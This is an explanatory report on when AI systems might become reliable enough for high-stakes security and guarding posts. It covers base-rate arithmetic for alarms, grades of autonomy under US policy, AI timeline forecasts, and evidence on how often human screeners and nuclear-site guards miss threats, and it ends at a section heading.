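# When AI Could Be Reliable Enough for High-Stakes Security and Guarding Work

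## What is a high-stakes guarding job, and what does reliable mean in it?

Guarding means keeping people, places, goods or information safe from someone who might harm them. In the United States, 1,262,100 people worked as security guards in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine, the government's database of occupations. People in nuclear site control rooms, network defense teams and armies do similar work under other names. AI systems now do part of this work by scanning camera footage, steering patrol robots and sorting alarms, mostly with a person deciding what happens next. When they could work without that person depends on the job and on what counts as doing it reliably.

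### Four tasks and five posts

O*NET OnLine lists fourteen tasks for a guard, from locking gates to adjusting the boiler. The security tasks fall into four kinds. Watching means noticing that something is there. Judging means deciding what it is and whether it matters. Responding means acting on it, for example by challenging a stranger, locking a door, calling the police or using force. Accounting means recording and explaining afterwards what happened and why, so a manager or a court can check it.

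A post is a defined guarding duty, such as staffing a gate or a control room. The four tasks differ considerably from post to post.

| Post | Watching | Judging | Responding | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site patrol | Going round fences, doors and windows | Burglar, or someone out of the rain? | Challenge the person, call the police | Log of the round and anything amiss |
| Entry screening | Reading X-ray images, checking passes | Knife, or belt buckle? | Search, admit or turn away | Record of refusals and reasons |
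| Alarm monitoring | Following sensors and cameras on a console | Intruder, or deer? | Send the response force | Timed record of each alarm |
| Network defence | Following traffic and system logs | Attack, or an administrator working late? | Cut off a machine, lock an account | Incident report with the evidence |
| Armed sentry duty | Observing the approaches to a position | Attacker, civilian or friend? | Warn, then fire | Answer to a commander or court for the force used |

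People in the security trade tend to see judgment as the limit of what can be automated. *From Guards to Guardians*, a 2025 article in the trade magazine Security Management, gives a typical example. At 3:42 a.m. a camera system flags someone who keeps approaching a side entrance and retreating in the rain. An analyst watches the video, checks the access logs and concludes that the person probably wants shelter. In an Observer opinion piece, a robot comes upon a person lying on the pavement, who could be an assault victim, unconscious or drunk. Both examples are invented, and a vice president at Allied Universal, a large guarding company, co-wrote the magazine article. The examples show that images alone often can't settle what is happening, but not that only a person can settle it, since one of the analyst's steps was to check a log, which software can also do.

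In *Responsible AI in Security*, Matusek, who directs AI strategy at the security software company Genetec, makes a different case for keeping people in the job. He says a human operator should decide whether to call the police, order an evacuation or open a door in an emergency, partly because such moments are ambiguous and take skill to judge. He also argues that someone has to be accountable for the outcome, which better software alone would not change.

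Accounting gets the least attention of the four tasks, and people may be worse at it than employers suppose. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested twelve employees of a security operations centre (SOC), where staff monitor networks for attacks, on real alarms from their own workplace. They sorted true alarms from false ones correctly in 83% of cases but hardly ever gave a correct justification. The sample was small and came from one centre, but the result suggests that an AI that is often right but cannot properly explain why would not be so different from the staff it replaced.

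### What makes a post high-stakes

A guarding job is high-stakes when a failure can cause an irreversible loss, such as a death or a stolen secret. Most guarding jobs are not high-stakes. If a guard in a clothes shop overlooks a thief, the shop loses a coat. In high-stakes jobs, real threats are usually rare, so the guard gets little practice and the employer gets little evidence of how the guard would perform. The threat is also usually a person who plans ahead and looks for the weak spot, so average performance would be the wrong measure of reliability. *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization* (Bandlow, Jones and colleagues, 2016) models site security on the assumption that the intruder knows every defence, and scores a site by the path on which guards are least likely to stop the intruder in time.

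The remaining feature is that there is little time to correct an error. Engineers who protect nuclear sites divide the job into detection, delay and response. An alarm sounds, an operator decides whether it is real, and a response force sets out while walls and locked doors slow the intruder down. Delay counts only from the moment of detection, so a fence that nobody watches gives the response force no extra time. Detection includes the operator's decision. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2024), which designs such systems, summarize this as "no assessment = no detection".

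In a training example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an intruder needs 130 seconds to cross the perimeter, get through two doors, gather the material and leave. The response force needs 50 seconds. If the alarm sounds once the intruder has crossed the perimeter, which takes 30 seconds, 100 seconds remain, 50 more than the response force needs. In a separate model, Bandlow and colleagues assume that an operator takes 45 seconds to assess one alarm. Applied to the Oak Ridge example, that would leave a margin of five seconds, too little for an operator to dismiss the alarm and then reconsider.

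### Two kinds of error

A guard can be wrong in two ways. A miss is a real threat that the guard fails to notice or stop. A false alarm is a harmless event that the guard treats as a threat. The two trade off, because a system set to react to fainter signs catches more weapons but also flags more belt buckles. How much each error matters depends on the base rate, which is the share of everything the guard sees that is a real threat.

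Suppose 10,000 people a day pass through a gate and one in a million carries a hidden weapon. The screening system detects 99% of weapons and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. One armed person arrives every 100 days on average, so the system makes one true detection in roughly 100 days. In the meantime it flags about 100 harmless people every day. The chance that any given alarm is real follows from Bayes' theorem:

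(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

That is about one alarm in 10,000, from a system that a brochure could fairly call 99% accurate.

Overall accuracy is close to useless here. Almost everyone at the gate is harmless, so it measures almost nothing except how often the system classifies harmless people correctly. A detector that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9999% of people correctly and miss every weapon.

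Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as going from 90% to 99% success or from 99% to 99.9%. A claim about nines means little unless we know what the failures are counted against. The gate misses one armed person in 100, which is two nines. Counted per person who walks through, the same gate misses once in 100 million, which is eight nines. Counted over time, it would let an armed person through about once in 27 years, so its owners could easily spend a whole career believing that it had no flaw. The figure that matters for protection is failure on demand, which means failure when protection is needed, counted per threat and not per hour or per visitor.

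Adding nines to the detection rate would barely change the chance that an alarm is real. Even at 99.99% detection, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in a million, which is four more nines.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same pattern in network defence. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion record would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Cutting detection from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate only reduced the share of real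 alarms from about 66% to 58%. He assumed his inputs rather than measuring them, but false alarms still limit how useful a detector can be wherever threats are rare.

### The people who answer the alarms

A guard who checks all 100 alarms a day at the gate will search about 10,000 harmless people for each armed one, and will learn, correctly, that the next alarm is almost certainly false. The workload itself is feasible, since 100 checks at 45 seconds each take 75 minutes.

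Axelsson thought that a low share of real alarms would quickly teach a security officer to ignore all of them. He added that burglars have long known to tackle an alarm system in the daytime, when staff are used to it going off for no reason. Twenty-three years later, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied the same problem in *99% False Positives*, asking what analysts in security operations centres make of such alarms. Bandlow and colleagues collect earlier experiments on how people react to unreliable alarms. Some people respond late, some switch the alarm off, and some respond only as often as past alarms have proved real. A guard at the gate who responded in this last way would take one alarm in 10,000 seriously. Even a much milder lapse makes the gate less reliable. If tired guards wave through one real alarm in ten, the gate as a whole stops 89% of weapons instead of 99%, losing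 a whole nine of reliability with no change in the machine.

Where alarms are more frequent, the backlog itself becomes a danger. Bandlow and colleagues modelled a site with 272 sensors around one target. At the most sensitive setting, the sensors produce 2,720 alarms a day, but one operator can clear at most 1,920, so the backlog never clears and the chance of stopping an intruder falls to zero. With three operators, that chance can reach 99.92%. Bandlow and colleagues had no data on real operators and chose their numbers for illustration, so the exact thresholds mean little, but the model still shows that a more sensitive sensor can make an understaffed site less safe.

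The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. If the response is a quick look in a bag, 100 false alarms a day are a nuisance that many sites would accept. But an office tower could not be evacuated 100 times a day. An armed sentry that had the gate's error rates and acted on every alarm would fire on 100 harmless people a day.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes firsthand an armed false alarm. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos concludes that in close ground combat, machines should inform the decision to shoot but never make it. The episode shows that this kind of false alarm cannot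 be undone, but it only partly supports his conclusion, because a human made the error and all his sources agreed.

A sentry that never fires would also be unreliable, because it would protect nobody even though it would have no false alarms. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires developers to minimise unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. The directive adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

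### Three grades of autonomy

When AI will be reliable enough depends on how much it does by itself. In the lowest grade of autonomy, the AI advises by flagging a person or an event, and a human decides. In the middle grade, it acts under supervision, locking a door or cutting off a computer while a human watches and can step in. In the highest grade, it acts alone.

The Department of Defense makes nearly the same distinctions for weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can halt it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The department classes it as autonomous, along with weapons that have no such supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that these categories depend on the human's role, not on how advanced the technology is. That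 makes them easy to apply to a gate or a control room, though only by analogy, because the department's directive excludes unarmed platforms and cyber operations.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticized writers in July 2026 for routinely using the terms for these grades interchangeably. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) adds that readers of the directive think of the drone or the missile, when the software that commands many of them may be choosing the target. In guarding, too, a program in a control room often makes the decisions, not the robot at the fence. The definitions may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of June 5, though no revised text had become public by early December.

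Existing rules treat the grades differently. Under the 2023 directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. In civilian work, the Department of Homeland Security forbids arrests, searches and seizures based solely on an AI's output, which keeps much of its screening in the advisory grade. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reported in October 2026 that the department's chief AI officer can now waive the ban where law and government-wide policy allow.

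The advisory grade protects against false alarms, because a person can catch them, but not against misses. At the gate, nobody takes a second look at the 9,900 people a day whom the system does not flag. An AI that chooses what the guard sees acts alone on everything it leaves out, so its miss rate needs to be as low as if it worked without a guard.

The value of supervision depends on how much time the supervisor has to prevent or undo a mistake. A network analyst who finds that the software has locked out a colleague can usually restore access in a minute. A guard who has five seconds to respond at a perimeter, or who is supervising an armed system, will usually learn of a mistake only after it has happened. In those jobs, a supervised system has to be about as reliable as one that acts alone.

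## When do forecasters expect machines to be reliable enough?

Hardly anyone has forecast when an AI could guard a post alone. The forecasts that mention guards are about jobs or sales, and the forecasts about AI working alone mostly concern software and office work. Neither kind includes how often the AI would fail when it needed to act, so anyone who applies them to a gate or a control room has to estimate that rate themselves.

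### Forecasts about guards

The best-known estimate for guards comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University gave an 84% probability that computers could do a security guard's job, perhaps within a decade or two. Machine learning researchers helped them label 70 occupations as automatable or not. A statistical model extended those judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needs. The 84% therefore reflects how closely guarding resembles jobs that experts thought a computer could do, and no machine was tested on guard work to produce it.

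Guard employment in the United States grew from a little over a million in 2012 to about 1.26 million in 2024. This is evidence against reading Frey and Osborne's figure as a forecast of layoffs, but weaker evidence against the figure itself, because they were estimating what would become technically possible, not how many guards employers would keep.

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, made a bolder forecast in 2016, when he expected radiologists' jobs to disappear within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against regulating AI, quotes his explanation of the error. He said that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had modelled the whole profession on a former student who only interpreted scans. Forecasters could easily make both mistakes about guards, because a company that can watch cameras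 more cheaply may watch more sites, and most guards do much besides watching.

Current projections for guard jobs differ. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected little or no change in the number of guards between 2024 and 2034. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which draws on a survey of employers, put guards among the occupations likely to lose the most jobs by 2030. But even a steep fall would be weak evidence that machines had become reliable, because a clothes shop might sensibly replace its guard with cameras that miss more thieves if it saves more than it loses to the extra theft.

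Enrique Lopezlira, who directs research on low-wage work at the University of California, Berkeley's Labor Center, doesn't expect robots to replace guards in the near future. He expects employers to move guards towards the hardest and riskiest parts of the job, according to Kurir's *Robotski psi preuzimaju obezbeđenje ljudi*, a Serbian article based on Business Insider's reporting. If he is right, high-stakes posts will be among the last that robots take over. According to the same article, a robot dog saves $80,000 to $130,000 a year for each post staffed round the clock. Asylon, which makes such robots, had only about 50 of them working for 25 customers.

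In the security trade, opinions tend to favor what the speaker sells. Security Today's *How Long Until AI Takes Your Job?* said in 2025 that the takeover had already begun. It relied on two executives of Robotic Assistance Devices, which sells an AI that watches camera feeds and warns off intruders. In Nagraj (2026), *Robots ‘will not replace bodyguards’ despite rise of AI in private security*, the reassurance comes from the head of a Dubai firm that supplies bodyguards. Neither article is much use for setting a date, but the Security Today article does concede, against its sources' interest, that human officers will still step in when the stakes are high.

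### Forecasts about AI in general

Forecasters of AI in general have been more willing to give dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) revised the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but gave lower odds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a poll of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events).

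Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, spoke of a "decade of agents" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). An agent is an AI that carries out tasks by itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did.

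| Who and when | Event forecast | Date or probability | What it implies for guarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Computers could do a guard's job | 84%, over perhaps one or two decades | Much of the job may be automatable, at an unknown failure rate |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | Change in the number of US guards, 2024–34 | Little or none | People stay, perhaps with different duties |
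| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Employers cut guard jobs | By 2030 | Replacement may be cheap enough, not necessarily safe enough |
| Observer, April 2026 | Yearly size of the security robot market | $19.18 billion in 2026, $45.31 billion in 2033 | More robots on patrol, with people still deciding |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 | Faster progress on guarding software, if anyone directs it there |
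| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Expert-level alarm monitoring and network defence |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | As for the automated researcher above |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 | Covers control rooms and networks, but not patrols or armed posts |
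| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028 | One failure in five, far too many for a high-stakes post |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents can work like an employee or intern | About a decade | A useful colleague, though employers supervise interns |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI transforms the economy and society | Over decades | Slowest where mistakes cost lives |

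The panel's middle estimate of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree, at some point before 2100, that such an AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Under the same assumption, there is a 25% chance that this happens before 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

The panel's definition also requires the AI to outperform professionals on only 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. An AI could meet this definition for alarm monitoring while doing worse than a person on the other 10%. That may not matter much in an office, but at a nuclear site those tasks could include recognising an attack.

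### Why the dates are so far apart

Forecasters who expect a few years mostly extend current trends. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a version simple enough to do by hand. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put the uplift at 2 in August. He estimated that the gain, which is the uplift minus one, doubles every five months. At an uplift of about 20, he thought, an AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up its AI. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, so the time needed is:

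log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That calculation points to about May 2028, but the date is sensitive to the doubling time. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff after correcting for one unusually strong model, gives November 2027.

New evidence then moved the dates again. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

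All of these dates depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. Applying them to guarding also means assuming that an AI able to do AI research would soon produce reliable guards. Such an AI could speed up the engineering, but researchers need to measure reliability to improve it, and only one armed person arrives every 100 days at the gate described earlier. Without staged attacks to supply more cases, even a brilliant researcher would need decades of data from that gate to tell 99% detection from 99.9%.

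Karpathy's estimate of a decade came mainly from intuition. He told Patel that agents lacked memory and couldn't use computers properly, and that these problems seemed solvable but hard. After about 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed or fail, he said, it "just feels like a decade". Later in the interview he argued that each nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work as the last, and said that his five years at Tesla had yielded two or three. For half the alarms at the example gate to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to improve by four nines. At Tesla's pace that would take roughly seven to ten years.

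The premise is that better AI does not make the next nine of reliability much easier to achieve. The record of self-driving cars can help test this. Karpathy had a low opinion of AI agents in October, but the next generation of models changed his view. Within three months he was writing most of his code by instructing agents in English, as The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reported.

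Karpathy changed his view of whether agents are useful, but still thought they needed human judgement and oversight, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*. By October 2026 he was describing agents that finish years of expert work in weeks. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports his worry that people can't keep up with checking what thousands of agents produce. An agent can therefore become far more capable without becoming any easier to supervise. His estimate of a decade now looks far too long for useful agents, but may still be about right for agents that nobody has to check.

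Narayanan and Kapoor instead place the delay after the laboratory result, which they think matters only once companies have built products around it and organisations have changed how they work. That takes longest where a mistake could kill someone. In a July 2026 lecture, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that their framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He argued that even then, no single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

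This argument assumes that institutions determine how quickly AI is adopted, which fits some security jobs better than others. Senior US officials must approve most autonomous weapons, but a warehouse owner who wants to replace a night guard with cameras needs no such permission, and may do it before the cameras are reliable. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect late dates for armed sentries, but a weaker one for ordinary patrols. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave a date decades away, but it was forecasting when AI would have the ability, not when employers would use it.

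Other people give no date because they think a person should always decide. The Observer piece presents this as a boundary from Dubai to New York, where robots observe and humans decide. But its main argument is technical, that language models have no grounded understanding of the physical world and confidently make things up when something unexpected happens. That amounts to a forecast that the models will not improve enough, and better models could prove it wrong.

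Better models would not address Matusek's point that someone has to be accountable. But that argument assumes people can be accountable only for decisions they make themselves. A factory manager is accountable for an automatic sprinkler system without approving each time it goes off. Lawmakers and employers decide whether the same arrangement is acceptable for a locked door or a gun, and they can change their minds, as the Department of Homeland Security did when it allowed waivers to its ban on AI-only arrests.

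### How good have the forecasters been?

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress over the past year and a half. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that the advances company leaders expected within six months would take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

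Some forecasts badly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher concluded in March that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

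Forecasters who expected the fastest progress were closer, but their dates were too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. By August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November Lifland moved his median for an automated researcher from about 2030 to 2027. A date that can shift by three years in one update is a poor basis for planning a site's defences, even though it is good practice to revise forecasts on new evidence.

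Todd's scores are a reason to distrust the later dates in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel consists of the kinds of people who had predicted slower progress than occurred, and it answered in April and May, before METR's estimate. Still, the misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many had the same cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, so many of his own forecasts assumed something in between. The acceleration did last, which made those forecasts too slow.

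Whether the lesson carries over from capability to reliability is much less clear. A score of 94% on FrontierMath was an astonishing result, years ahead of schedule, but a guard that stopped 94% of armed intruders would let through about one in 17. That is barely more than "one nine" of reliability, or 90%. Test scores can therefore rise sharply and still fall far short of what a high-stakes post requires. From 94%, a system would need to cut its failures sixfold to reach 99% and sixtyfold to reach 99.9%.

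Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Hanania argues that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but that the transformation of the world others predicted hasn't happened yet. Low reliability could explain the delay, but so could slow institutions.

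*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Naam, cites more direct evidence from OpenAI's data on the length of workplace tasks its AI could complete with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than benchmark trends implied. Even these data allow one failure in five, and they cover office work where nobody was trying to make the AI fail. Todd's lesson therefore applies best to the watching and judging in a guard's job, where AI may match experts sooner than most forecasters expect. It gives much less reason to expect that anyone could leave an AI alone with an armed intruder sooner than forecast.

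## How reliable must a guard be, and how reliable are people?

An employer can require an AI guard to do at least as well as the people who hold the post now, or it can set a maximum failure rate in advance, as engineers do for aircraft and chemical plants, and hold any guard to it, human or machine. The first standard is harder to set than it sounds, because hardly any employer knows how often its own guards miss real threats. The best public evidence comes from places that someone deliberately attacked.

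### Undercover tests at airports

*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports, citing officials, that undercover investigators in 2015 got fake explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, a miss rate of about 96%. With so few attempts, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 88% to 99%, which is very poor even at the low end. One investigator set off the metal detector, and the screener who then patted him down still missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

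The department's inspector general, Roth (2015), in *TSA*, testified that auditors without any special knowledge or training tested checkpoints at eight airports in 2015 and got consistent results. They tested the checkpoint as a whole and found faults in the technology, the procedures and the staff. These tests don't fit the explanation for earlier failures given by the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. He told Congress in 2013 that the testers were "super terrorists" who knew every procedure from the inside.

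By 2013 every body scanner had software that drew a box around anything suspicious on an outline of the passenger, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015). The 96% therefore reflects people working with machines, not human eyesight alone. An AI that replaced only the people would use the same scanners and procedures.

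When the inspector general repeated the exercise in 2017, a source told ABC News that the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80% (Fortune, 2017). That would mean screeners caught about 20% of the test items, up from 4% in the earlier round. But the department classified the details of both rounds, so outsiders can't tell whether the screeners improved or the tests got easier. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) confirms only that screeners, equipment and procedures all had weaknesses.

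The inspector general issued a newer audit in November 2025, but no failure rate from it is public. The department restricted one key finding to 13 people, excluding the TSA's own leaders, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. A letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, cites press reports that some body scanners can't scan shoes, which passengers have been allowed to keep on since July 2025. Anyone who wants an AI to match airport screeners therefore has to rely on two leaked figures, the more recent of which is nine years old.

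The TSA also tests its own screening, and the results depend heavily on whether staff know they are being tested. *Aviation Security* (2019), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined about 15,600 of these tests, some run by local airport officials and others by teams from headquarters. At passenger checkpoints, the headquarters teams consistently recorded lower detection rates. One likely reason is that local tests were easier to recognise. At one airport, the auditors saw the official in charge of testing standing at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener told them that colleagues often recognised a test because the local testers always used the same bag. A test that guards can recognise measures how well they perform when trying hard, rather than how well they perform on ordinary duty.

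### Tired eyes and rare threats

Psychologists have studied how well people stay alert through uneventful watches since the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He had volunteers watch a clock hand that moved in small steps and report the occasional double step. The test ran for more than two hours, and even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*. Detection fell by roughly ten percentage points after the first half hour.

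Rare targets are easier to miss, even for an observer who is fresh. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. In a follow-up with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the miss rate rose from 20% to 46% when the share of bags with a banned item fell from 50% to 2%.

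Professional training doesn't seem to cure this. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the same weakness in new TSA screeners. The screeners went through five sets of X-rays, and banned items were common only in the fourth. They spotted a larger share of the items in that set, and some of the improvement carried over into the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

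*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people became much more likely to say that nothing was there, but they showed no consistent loss of ability to tell a target from a harmless object. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. A person's threshold for raising the alarm therefore rises when targets are rare, whereas software keeps the threshold its owner sets, at least until someone retrains it. An AI that was no better than a new screener at telling a knife from a belt buckle could therefore outperform that screener after a year in which nobody brought a knife.

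The effect at a real post could be smaller or larger than in these experiments. It may be smaller because Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments where people were told after every picture whether they had been right, which rarely happens on the job, and because the smaller studies tended to report the most extreme results. But in most of the experiments 2–5% of pictures contained a target, which is far more often than a guard meets an attacker, so the real effect could also be larger. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of rounds of a phone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting items that almost never appeared. Nobody has run such an experiment at one threat in a million, the base rate assumed for the example gate.

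Airports try to counteract the effect by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students searching for letters. Planted targets reduced misses, but mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones. A screener who sees a fake pistol every hour may stay alert for pistols without getting better at noticing an unfamiliar bomb.

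### Mock attacks and real break-ins

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests how guards at nuclear plants respond to an attack, as well as how they watch for one, by staging mock assaults at each plant on a three-year cycle. Its inspectors walk the site, study the defence plan and write attack scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from special operations troops. A mock adversary force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor. The commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025, one or two of them at a factory that handles weapons-usable uranium. The commission rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective.

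Two failures in 33 exercises is about 6%, although such a small sample would also fit a true rate of 1% or 20%. The rate was much higher in the 1990s, when 27 of 57 plants failed to stop the attackers in exercises, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear security, but he too puts recent failures at only 5–10% of plants a year. The rules and exercises changed in between, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is large enough to suggest that people improve considerably when someone keeps staging attacks on them and fixing what fails.

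These exercises test tactics well but don't reliably show whether anybody would notice a real attack on an ordinary night. The plant keeps its normal guards on duty and brings in a second force to fight the mock attackers, so the defenders know that an attack is coming. The exercises may also become a weaker test of tactics, because after 2028 the commission plans to watch a single exercise that each plant conducts for itself.

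In 2012, guards failed to notice intruders at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium and planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. On July 28, three peace activists cut through three fences and defaced the storage building. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the alarms had worked. Guards knew at once that several had gone off, but nobody promptly went to look. One officer pointed a camera at the area but missed the intruders on the screen. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to drive up noticed the activists only when they approached the car to surrender.

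Two months earlier, a government assessment had rated Y-12's probability of detecting intruders as high. The inspector general did not dispute this but pointed out that the assessment covered only the alarm system. An AI watching the same screen might well have spotted the activists, but it would have had no footage from the fixed camera covering the place where they broke in, which had been out of service for about six months.

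The Louvre lost jewels worth €88 million in October 2025 through a similar combination of failures. Newsday, citing the official inquiry, reported that only one of the two cameras covering the break-in point worked and that staff had too few screens to follow the footage live. *Louvre robbery would have been foiled if police alerted 30 seconds earlier* (Soufi Burridge and Shalvey, 2025) reports that the head of the inquiry, Noël Corbin, told senators that the working camera showed the thieves cutting through the window, but nobody was watching the feed. Police first went to the wrong place and missed the thieves by about 30 seconds.

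A 2019 audit had warned that a ladder could reach the balcony the thieves used, but the museum had not acted on the warning, according to Smithsonian magazine. *Louvre heist a 'deafening wake-up call'* (Connor, 2025) reported that France's state auditor blamed years of underinvestment in security. Software that watched every feed could plausibly have gained the missing 30 seconds, but the same management would have had to buy and maintain it.

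Break-ins show that a guard post can fail, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the would-be intruders the guards deterred. Unannounced tests come closest to measuring how often guards fail when someone attacks, though only for the attacks the testers thought to try. An employer who wants an AI to match human guards should therefore run the same unannounced tests on both, at the same post and with the same equipment. Even then, the AI could match the guards' score while missing more dangerous intruders, if it stopped more clumsy ones.

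### Standards that engineers use

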